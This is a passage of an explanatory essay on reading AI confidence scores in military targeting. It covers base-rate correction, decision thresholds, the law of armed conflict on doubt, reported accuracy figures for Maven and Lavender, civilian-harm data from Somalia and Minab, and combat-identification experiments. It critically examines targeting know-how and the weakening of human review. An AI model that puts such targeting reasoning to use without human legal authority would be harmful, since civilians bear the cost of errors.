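For a soldier near a village at noon, 42 percent is a better estimate than 59. A comparison with groups of three men carrying tools near a village at harvest time would be better still. But if the test included only 12 such groups and five were hostile, the true share could plausibly be from about 20 to 70 percent. Choosing which cases to compare with is what philosophers call the reference class problem. It has no general solution, and in practice people use the most similar cases they have enough of.

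Someone has to decide which groups in the test data are "deemed" hostile, because hostility, unlike a tank, often isn't visible in a picture. If analysts decided by watching video, the score at best predicts what an analyst would have concluded. If those analysts were too quick to call young men near a road hostile, the software would learn the same error and still look calibrated in the test.

The soldier may have information that the software lacks. Eichler and Thompson give the example of local fighters who wear a particular style of clothing, which the soldier could send the drone to look for. This is a good use of local knowledge if the score doesn't already account for it. But the application in the scenario already uses location and appearance, so a soldier who raises the estimate because the men are in a dangerous area may be counting the same evidence twice.

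### When targets are rare

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined objects that are targets. For example, a detector might examine 10,000 objects, catching 90 percent of the targets and falsely flagging 5 percent of the other objects.

| Targets among the 10,000 | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
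| 1,000 (one in ten) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (one in a thousand) | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. The detector is equally good in every row, but when targets are rare, even a small percentage of the many other objects outnumbers them. In symbols, with b for the base rate, r for the share of targets caught and f for the share of other objects falsely flagged,

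precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When one object in a hundred is a target, the detector would have to flag only about one in 2,000 non-targets, instead of one in 20, to get back to 95 percent precision.

An operator who hears that a system has "a false positive rate of 1 percent" should ask what the 1 percent is a percentage of. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025), a legal study of software that proposes targets, defines the rate as the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags, but later uses the same term in an example for the share of flagged people who are not targets. The two shares can differ widely. If one person in a hundred is a target, and a system flags half of all targets and 1 percent of everyone else, then about two thirds of the people it flags are not targets.

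Base rates in war also change quickly. Ralston (1999) notes in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* that after several days of a successful air campaign, 99 percent of the unknown aircraft may be friendly. A much larger share of the alarms from an identification system that worked well on the first day would then be false, even though the system had no fault.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

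A simple formula adjusts a calibrated score when only the base rate has changed. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 90 percent is odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1.

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a target in use / odds of a target in the test)

Suppose a score of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, is calibrated on test data in which half the objects were targets. The odds of a target in the test were 1 to 1. If only one object in ten is a target where the system now operates, the odds there are 1 to 9. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, which is a probability of 50 percent.

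The formula works because a score of 90 percent on balanced data means that the score turned up nine times as often on targets as on other objects. Statisticians call that number the likelihood ratio, and it doesn't depend on how many targets there are. If the 59 percent on the soldier's tablet came from balanced data and one group in ten on this trail is hostile, the corrected figure is 14 percent. If four in five are hostile, it is 85 percent.

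The formula assumes that both targets and other objects look to the sensor as they did in testing. If the other objects in the test were mostly cars and the drone is now over farmland full of tractors, the nine-to-one ratio may no longer hold. The correction would not have helped the program in Simpson's test, where the sensor and the angle had changed, and it can't fix a score that was never calibrated.

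Someone also has to estimate the new base rate. Ralston would take it from the intelligence work that staffs do before an operation. Such an estimate is usually rough, and the result depends heavily on it. If the true base rate could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, the score of 90 percent becomes anything from 32 to 69 percent. Better knowledge of where civilians are would narrow that range. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a US program begun in 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilians before attacks, and that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025.

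### How the costs of errors set a threshold

Even a perfectly corrected probability doesn't tell the soldier what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If p is the chance that the group is hostile, acting against it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

If it is nine times as bad to strike a harmless group as to let a hostile one pass, the threshold for a strike is 90 percent. The threshold for a closer look with the drone might be 10 percent or less, because an unnecessary look uses a few minutes of battery, while missing an ambush could get people killed. At 59 percent, the soldier in the scenario should investigate but not call for a strike.

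Ralston worked this out for five designations, from "hostile" through three grades of "unknown" to "friend", using penalties for errors that were invented for illustration and assuming that 90 percent of the aircraft were friends. An aircraft must have at least a 90 percent probability of being an enemy to be designated "hostile", and at least 41 percent to be designated "unknown-assume enemy", the next grade down. An aircraft at 59 percent would therefore be designated "unknown-assume enemy", and in Ralston's scheme generally only "hostile" leads to an attack.

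The same study shows how much evidence is needed to identify an enemy when the base rate of hostile aircraft is low. It combines four imaginary sources: a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, a radar that recognises aircraft types, a visual observer, and a network that shares tracks. If all four indicate an enemy, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.25 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 270. If 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, the chance that this one is hostile is then 97 percent. If 99 percent are friendly, the chance is only 73 percent, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to declare any aircraft hostile, whatever the sensors show. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently, so it would not be valid for two analysts watching the same video.

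Ralston leaves it to command authorities to judge how bad each mistake would be, given such things as the payload of an enemy aircraft and the political consequences of shooting down a friendly one. An operator has no basis for making this judgement alone, and a software supplier is even less qualified to make it. If no commander chooses a threshold, the software's default still implies such a judgement. A default of 50 percent, for example, treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

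A threshold also works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a commander chooses 90 percent because a wrongful strike seems nine times as bad as a missed enemy. If detections that score 90 percent are right only 60 percent of the time, the system behaves as if a wrongful strike were only one and a half times as bad as a missed enemy.

Passing the threshold is still not permission to fire. "Hostile" on a tablet could mean that the men belong to an enemy force, that they are armed, or that they seem about to attack, and the law treats these differently. Attackers may target enemy fighters and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. They may not target other civilians, or fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The score also doesn't measure whether the strike would do excessive harm to people nearby, or whether the soldier has the authority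 to order it.

### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

The main treaty rule is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977 and binds 174 states, though not the United States. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023 to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

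Neither rule requires complete certainty, the law professor Michael Schmitt writes in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). The Manual expressly allows a commander to attack despite some doubt if he or she decides in good faith on the information available and takes feasible precautions to verify the target. Schmitt argues that the drafters of the 1977 rule never meant for just any doubt to prevent an attack, because armies have always had to act under uncertainty.

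Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf explains "feasible" as what is practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. States may weigh lost time, extra resources and danger to their own troops against a precaution, but on Wolf's reading they must take it when its benefit to civilians is greater.

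In the trail scenario, the drone is already in the air, and the men would need roughly ten minutes to walk the kilometre. Another look would take little time or effort and might show whether they are carrying rifles or shovels, so it is hard to see how the soldier could lawfully call for a strike without it. If the same men were already shooting at the platoon, the soldier would have less time to verify, but the gunfire would be much better evidence than the score.

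Wolf also treats the choice of threshold as a precaution. In one example, 99 percent of people who match every feature a system looks for are targets, but half of all targets don't match every feature. Lowering the threshold to 90 percent of the features catches more targets but also puts more civilians on the list. A commander has to weigh these effects against each other, and so needs to know how often the system is wrong at each threshold. Wolf therefore names measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution.

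### Whether legal certainty can be a percentage

Lawyers disagree about whether to express the required certainty as a number. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that doubt is a kind of uncertainty and so is easy to quantify. Because software needs exact parameters, armed forces that use it will have to define the level of certainty below which doubt exists. Vestner gives 80 percent as an example and accepts that the figure may vary with the situation and the target, but says it should never fall below 50 percent, because the attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

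In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject a single threshold because it doesn't reflect how forces select targets or properly balance military needs against the protection of civilians. In the 2023 article, Schmitt proposes weighing, case by case, the value of the target against the harm if the identification is wrong, so an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The US Manual doesn't set a number either, and states that the law does not require "a fixed standard of evidence or proof" (quoted in Lawless 2023, *The Civilian Presumption's Durability*). According to Lawless, a squad leader in a fierce firefight may act with considerable doubt, while a staff planning a strike on one person over several days needs much stronger evidence.

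Lawless concedes that this flexibility might make the presumption so weak in the most intense fighting that it is fair to ask whether it is still a presumption. Brian Cox, a former soldier and military lawyer, complains in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023) that the Manual gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption.

Schmitt's and Vestner's positions are closer than they appear. Schmitt's balancing has the same form as the formula above, in which the threshold depends on the stakes, and Vestner also allows different thresholds for different situations. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can put useful numbers on those stakes in advance. Schmitt's doubts seem justified, since an army can't list every situation beforehand and there is no agreed way to weigh a civilian life against a military gain.

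A more practical weakness of Vestner's proposal is that the 80 percent is meant to be the statistical likelihood that the target is legitimate, and a classifier's score may not measure that. On the trail, the score of 59 percent passes the 50 percent minimum, but it falls to 14 percent after correction for a base rate of one in ten. A force that applied a legal threshold to raw scores would not know what likelihood it was actually requiring.

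A number can still be evidence without being the legal test. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which deals with whether images and intercepts are authentic, argues that the law sets no fixed numerical threshold, but that a calibrated statement of confidence is the best way to meet the legal standard. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* similarly argues that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. For a confidence score, that would include checking how often such scores have been right in similar conditions.

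### Letting scores decide where humans check

Some proposals would give scores a larger role. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose letting the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk determine which stages of targeting need a human check. They expect thousands of targets a day in a large war. Checking 1,000 detections at one minute each would take analysts almost 17 hours of work, and many targets would have moved by then.

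The paper proposes a controller that takes two inputs from 0 to 100, the model's confidence and a knob setting for how much risk the commander accepts. It sorts each input into "low", "moderate" and "high", with gradual transitions. For example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Together, these inputs activate four of nine rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule has a value for human involvement (0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate, 1 for maximum), and the controller averages these values. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

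With maximum involvement, a human verifies the output of every stage. With minimum involvement, software finds the target, chooses the weapon and checks for danger to friendly forces and civilians, and a human makes only the final decision to fire. Lowrance and colleagues reserve that decision for humans in all cases. They would also have analysts search sensor data without cues from the software, to find targets it missed.

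The proposal has advantages over checking everything. Analysts get tired, and they rush their checks when the queue is long. A commander near a city could turn the knob down to get more human checks, then turn it up when enemy tanks are about to overrun friendly troops in open country. If the scores were calibrated for current conditions, it would make sense to spend the analysts' time on the doubtful detections.

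But the paper treats the softmax output as the probability that the target is in the image. One caption says that the score "can be scaled to resemble" the chance of a correct classification, yet the design has no step to check whether this has been done successfully. The paper warns that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer will make mistakes on partly hidden ones in winter. The controller has no input for the season or any other sign that conditions have changed, although its designers say they could add more inputs.

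Simpson described a program that was 90 percent confident and 25 percent right. Suppose the risk tolerance is moderate, and the rules call for minimum human involvement when confidence is high and maximum involvement when it is low. With a score of 90, the program's detections would go through with minimum involvement. With a score of 25, which would match how often the program is right, they would go to an analyst at every stage. Overconfident scores thus remove human checks from the detections that most need them.

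The final human decision would catch some of the errors, but it would have far more to catch. Of 1,000 detections that skip the earlier checks, 50 are wrong if the detector is right 95 percent of the time, and 750 are wrong if it is right 25 percent of the time. A targeting officer who recognises four in five of the wrong ones would let through 10 in the first case and 150 in the second. That rate may be optimistic. Wolf expects a human check to depend on the time available, the officer's training and access to the underlying data, and warns that people tend to trust a machine's proposals too much. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also question the assumption that such systems assist human decisions without influencing them.

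The knob makes this harder to notice because its scale has no units. Lowrance and colleagues chose it because commanders would find it hard to relate the risk they accept to a confidence threshold. That is probably true, but a commander can't tell from a setting of 66 how many wrong targets to expect either. A display could instead show how many of every 100 unchecked detections were wrong in recent tests, and on what kind of images.

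The paper reports no experiment but proposes one as the next step. That experiment should include a detector with overconfident scores, because a test with only calibrated scores would mostly show that the controller saves time. In use, the simplest safeguard would be to send analysts a random sample of high-scoring detections, whatever the controller decides. If only a dozen of 50 detections that scored about 90 percent were real targets, the staff would know within an hour or so that the scores were wrong and could return to checking every stage.

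## Scores and accuracy figures in Maven and Lavender

The controller described by Lowrance and colleagues is only a proposal, but the US and Israeli militaries already use software that suggests targets in large numbers. The US military's Maven Smart System displays objects that image models have found in drone and satellite pictures. The Israeli military's Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers, rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Each system is known for one accuracy figure, 60 percent for Maven and 90 percent for Lavender, but neither figure is the chance that a particular target is correct.

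### What a Maven user sees

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, develops models that detect objects in images. The Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is Palantir, puts those detections on a map with other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a yellow box that appears around each possible target in live video. Users review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can then select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program.

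CSIS doesn't mention a score beside the box or a control for the threshold. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how an Army corps developed the system, omits the system's details because the military is still using it. Some threshold must exist, since a detector without one would cover the picture in boxes. These accounts don't explain who sets it or whether a user can look up the score behind a box. If users see only boxes, a detection that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

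The number of people reading those boxes has grown quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

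At that pace, reviewing a label can become a formality. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by the journalist Katrina Manson. One officer in the book describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Clicks like these are weak evidence that the detections were right. If developers counted every accepted box as correct, hasty reviewing would raise the system's measured accuracy, and scores fitted to those clicks would look calibrated when they weren't.

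The Army has been trying to train people as fast as it adds them. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026 and plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. It is unclear what, if anything, that course teaches about scores or error rates. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article about the Army's V Corps from DVIDS, the US military's news service, says the aim is "not to make every Soldier an AI expert" but to build systems that fit how units fight. That is reasonable, since operators can read a detection properly without knowing how a neural network works. But they do need to know how often recent detections were right in similar conditions, and practicing with the menus won't teach them that.

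### The 60 percent figure

Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to the article, these figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's models have probably changed since then. CSIS writes that the system's performance has improved dramatically since Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

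The 60 percent, like the 25 percent in Simpson's test, could be either the share of objects that the system finds or the share of its boxes that are correct. If Maven misses 40 of every 100 vehicles, the operator should search the parts of the picture without boxes, but if 40 of every 100 boxes are wrong, the operator should doubt the boxes.

Manson's book has earlier figures, some of them clearer. When Maven first went to Somalia, the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it was below 50 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026),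 a summary of an article in The Intercept, cites the book as reporting that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

Some of these differences come from distribution shift, as in Simpson's missile test. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

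An overall average doesn't show how accuracy varies with conditions. If a system is right 70 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in bad weather, and three quarters of the test images show clear weather, its average is 60 percent. An operator who relies on that average will expect twice as many correct identifications as the system delivers in bad weather, and too few in clear weather.

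Even the clear-weather figure is an average over a group of detections. A 70 percent average could come from a group in which half the detections are tanks in the open, with 90 percent correct, and half are trucks under trees, with 50 percent correct. A calibrated score would be near 0.9 for the tanks and near 0.5 for the trucks, so the operator would learn more from it than from the average. If nobody has checked the scores' calibration, the average for similar conditions is the safer starting point, and the score is useful mainly for deciding which detections to look at first.

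With analysts at 84 percent accuracy and Maven at 60, the analyst should usually be trusted when the two disagree. Suppose those figures apply to a simple question, tank or no tank, where both answers are equally common and the analyst's mistakes are independent of Maven's. When they disagree, the analyst is right in 78 percent of cases. When they agree, they are right in 89 percent, only five points better than the analyst alone, so an operator who feels much surer because Maven agrees is overrating the second opinion. The real gain is probably smaller still, because an analyst who looks at a picture with a yellow box already on it isn't giving an independent judgement.

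Maven's advantage is volume. CSIS quotes an assessment of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Because it searches everything, a detector that is less accurate than a human observer can still find objects the human never had time to look for. Using such a detector to decide where people look makes much more sense than counting its box as confirmation of what they found.

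### Lavender: two accounts

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely the person was to be a militant. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program combined patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address.

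The officers said that early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list, which at its longest had some 37,000 names. The army had no fixed rating at which it counted a person as a militant, so the list's length changed with the threshold. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

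The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own, stricter rules.

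Parts of the officers' and the military's accounts are compatible. Wood and colleagues also call Lavender essentially a database, but one in which each person has a risk score. They note that public information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with intelligence analysts. A directive can require an independent examination while officers with hundreds of names to process spend 20 seconds on each. But the officers say the software predicted who was a militant, and the military says it has no such software. Outsiders can't resolve that contradiction without documents that neither side has published. An instructor can use the officers' account as a case, provided the class also hears the denial, because it is detailed and comes from several people who would have little to gain from inventing it.

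### What a 90 percent sample check covers

If the officers described the sample correctly, its size is not a serious problem. For example, if staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, the true share would be between about 86 and 93 percent, allowing for chance alone. It is less clear what "confirmed" meant. The checkers could not ask the people concerned, and if they relied on the same phone records that produced the rating, they and the software could make the same mistake about a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than being a fighter, since Hamas ran Gaza's government. One of Abraham's sources complained that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers.

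The 20-second check would have removed few of the remaining errors. Confirming that a target is male catches cases in which the software has marked a woman, but not those in which it has marked a male teacher, a male police officer or a man who shares a fighter's name.

The sample also gives precision at only one threshold. When a commander lowers the threshold, everyone added to the list has a lower rating than the people already on it. If the ratings are informative, a smaller share of those added are fighters. The figures below are invented.

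| Lowest rating on the list | People added | Fighters among those added | Precision of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 90% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 75% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 5,000 (25%) | 50% |

If a staff checked its sample at a threshold of 90 and then lowered the threshold to 70, it would still be quoting 90 percent precision for a list on which only half the people are fighters. Of the 30,000 people it had just added, about 37 percent would be fighters. The better the ratings are at separating fighters from others, the more sharply precision falls once most of the fighters are already on the list. Each change of threshold should therefore be followed by a new sample from the newly added names, because a random draw from the whole list would also include people from the group already checked.

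The same table shows why nobody should apply a list's precision to each person on it. At the lowest threshold, 50 percent of the people on the list are fighters, but a person rated 95 is far more likely to be a fighter than one rated 72.

### Ranks that look like percentages

Lavender's rating from 1 to 100 can be read as a percentage chance only if it is calibrated. It could instead be a raw model output that a developer rescaled for convenience, or a percentile, which ranks a person against others. Abraham's sources described the rating as a likelihood, but the check they reported covered the marked group as a whole. Testing calibration would require separate checks at different ratings.

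A percentile is the clearest case of a score that is not a probability. In a city of one million adults, 10,000 are always in the top 1 percent, with ratings of 99 or more. If the city has 20,000 fighters, nearly all of those 10,000 could be fighters. If it has 200, at least 9,800 of the 10,000 are not fighters, and if it has none, 10,000 people still receive those ratings.

Air Force Times reports that Maven used the language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance in the war with Iran. A high rank means that a target would matter if it has been identified correctly. A suspected missile launcher could rank first because launchers are dangerous, even if the image used to identify it is very poor. Operators who see a rank, a score and a yellow box on the same screen need to know which of them, if any, indicates how certain the identification is.

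### Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy in tests matters because of its consequences in strikes. In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis by the journalist Namir Shabibi of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's detection models arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts of strikes and deaths for the two years on either side of that date, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

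| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to either increase. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, which can increase civilian deaths even if each identification is as accurate as before.

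The comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The troops in Somalia also disconnected the software at first, so the "after" period includes some time when Maven was present but not in use.

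Data on AI use are also missing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026, Airwars version) reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria in which Maven's algorithms helped remains classified. The military may not always know. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that a senior US official credited AI with helping to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, and that US Central Command later said it "did not know". Without a record of which strikes began with a detection, nobody can work out how often Maven's detections were right in combat. Death counts are also disputed. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia in early 2020, when Airwars had recorded dozens.

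*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to those who say it did, including Palantir, which told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. But the same data could not have shown a benefit either. If looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, a total of 79 would be an improvement. A useful test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules in the same months, but only the Pentagon has the records to do this.

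In one strike described in the article, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. Even if Barakat's account is true, Maven made no error in detecting a vehicle. A score of 99 percent for "vehicle" would have been justified, but it would not have indicated who was inside.

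### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had been inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

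More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified it. Air Force Times reported that they had received no official explanation as of late March. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because people had maintained the old data that went into Maven. None of these accounts involves an image model labeling the school as a military building, so Minab is not a known case of a wrong detection or a misleading confidence score.

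If the accounts are right, the error was in a record that someone had once verified but nobody had updated. Such a database entry usually has no confidence score, and on a map it can look more certain than a fresh detection marked 70 percent. Checking the entry's date and comparing the entry with a recent image might have caught the error.

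## Experiments with aids that tell soldiers friend from foe

Public information about Maven and Lavender doesn't show how their users would have acted if they had known how often the systems were right. Experimenters can test this by giving people an aid, setting its error rate and telling only some of them the rate. Several military experiments of this kind use an aid that is simpler than a target classifier and helps infantry soldiers avoid shooting at friendly troops. Its output is in words instead of percentages, but the soldiers still have to judge how much to trust it.

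### What "unknown" means

*Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research (Bryant, 2009), describes an aid that consists of an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The soldier points the rifle at someone, and the interrogator sends a laser signal. A working transponder decodes the signal and replies, which identifies the person as a friend. If there is no reply, the result is "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

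How often "unknown" means "enemy" depends on who is in the area. The figures below are invented and assume that 80 percent of friendly transponders work.

| People in the area | Enemies with no reply | Friends with no reply | Civilians with no reply | Share of "unknown" answers that are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 50 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 10 | 18 | 0 | 36% |
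| 10 enemies, 40 friends, 50 civilians | 10 | 8 | 50 | 15% |

The device works equally well in all three places. But a soldier who learned in the first that "unknown" nearly always means an enemy, and acted on that belief in the third, would mostly be shooting at civilians.

### Measuring reliance by readiness to shoot

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a soldier relies on an aid, because one who agrees with it may have reached the same conclusion alone. The Canadian project therefore used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) and how readily they shoot (response bias). Both measures are calculated from the hit rate, the share of enemies a person shoots, and the false alarm rate, the share of friends the person shoots.

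sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. Someone who shoots 84 percent of the enemies and 16 percent of the friends has a sensitivity of 2 and a response bias of 0. Someone who shoots 93 percent of the enemies and 31 percent of the friends also has a sensitivity of 2, but a response bias of −0.5. The two people are equally good at telling enemies from friends, but the second is more willing to shoot.

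An experimenter who knows how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is can calculate the best response bias, meaning how ready a soldier should be to shoot. If both mistakes are equally bad and half of the people are enemies, soldiers should shoot when what they see is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. If an "unknown" answer means an enemy four times out of five, they should shoot unless what they see is more than four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. Soldiers who rely on the aid appropriately will be readier to shoot after an "unknown" from a reliable aid than after one from an unreliable aid. A shift larger than the calculated one is overreliance, and a smaller one is underreliance.

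Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this measure in a 2009 study in *Human Factors*. Their 24 participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends in a simulation, both with and without the aid. Everyone used the aid at more than one level of reliability, but the experimenters told only half of them the level. Those who knew it matched their response bias more closely to the aid's reliability. The others had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was.

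The study also found that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief about its reliability did not correlate with reliance. Bryant concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. The more useful finding for instructors is that giving people a correct figure for the aid's reliability changed how readily they shot, while their own estimates were a poor guide to what they would do.

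This is encouraging but limited evidence for telling operators how reliable a system is. With 12 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between belief and reliance could easily have gone undetected. Bryant describes the people in another of the project's experiments as 28 army reservists but these 24 only as participants, so they may not have had any military training. The experimenters could also give them a correct figure because they had set the aid's reliability themselves, whereas a unit in a new area usually has no such figure.

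The experiment with the reservists shows that information about the situation can also shift response bias. In rounds where the instructions led them to expect a threat in the simulated village, the reservists reported more hostile people. They did not find significantly more of the real enemies, and they called slightly more friends and neutrals hostile. A briefing about the threat and a briefing about the aid can therefore shift a soldier's readiness to shoot in opposite directions.

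### When the aid is often wrong

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, argue that such aids reduce friendly fire only if gunners rely on them appropriately. They had 91 students judge 226 slides with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. These levels are well chosen because neither always following the aid nor always ignoring it works best at every level. Someone who can judge 75 percent of the slides correctly alone would do better by always following the 90 percent aid and worse by always following the 60 percent aid, which is wrong on about 90 of the 226 slides.

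Errors by the aid matter most when people cannot easily see the answer for themselves. In another experiment by Dzindolet's group, unreliable advice affected performance only on difficult tasks. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a 2003 Virginia Tech thesis, is consistent with that result. Twelve soldiers used an M16A2 rifle with an identification aid that was right either always or 60 percent of the time, while the experimenter varied how clearly they could see. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and this effect depended on visibility, but reliability did not significantly affect how many enemies they missed.

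People may follow advice that contains no information. In the two experiments of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants first decided whether someone was an enemy or a civilian ally, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse. They also felt less sure of their wrong answers and changed them more readily, so their doubts were partly justified.

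### False alarms and misses

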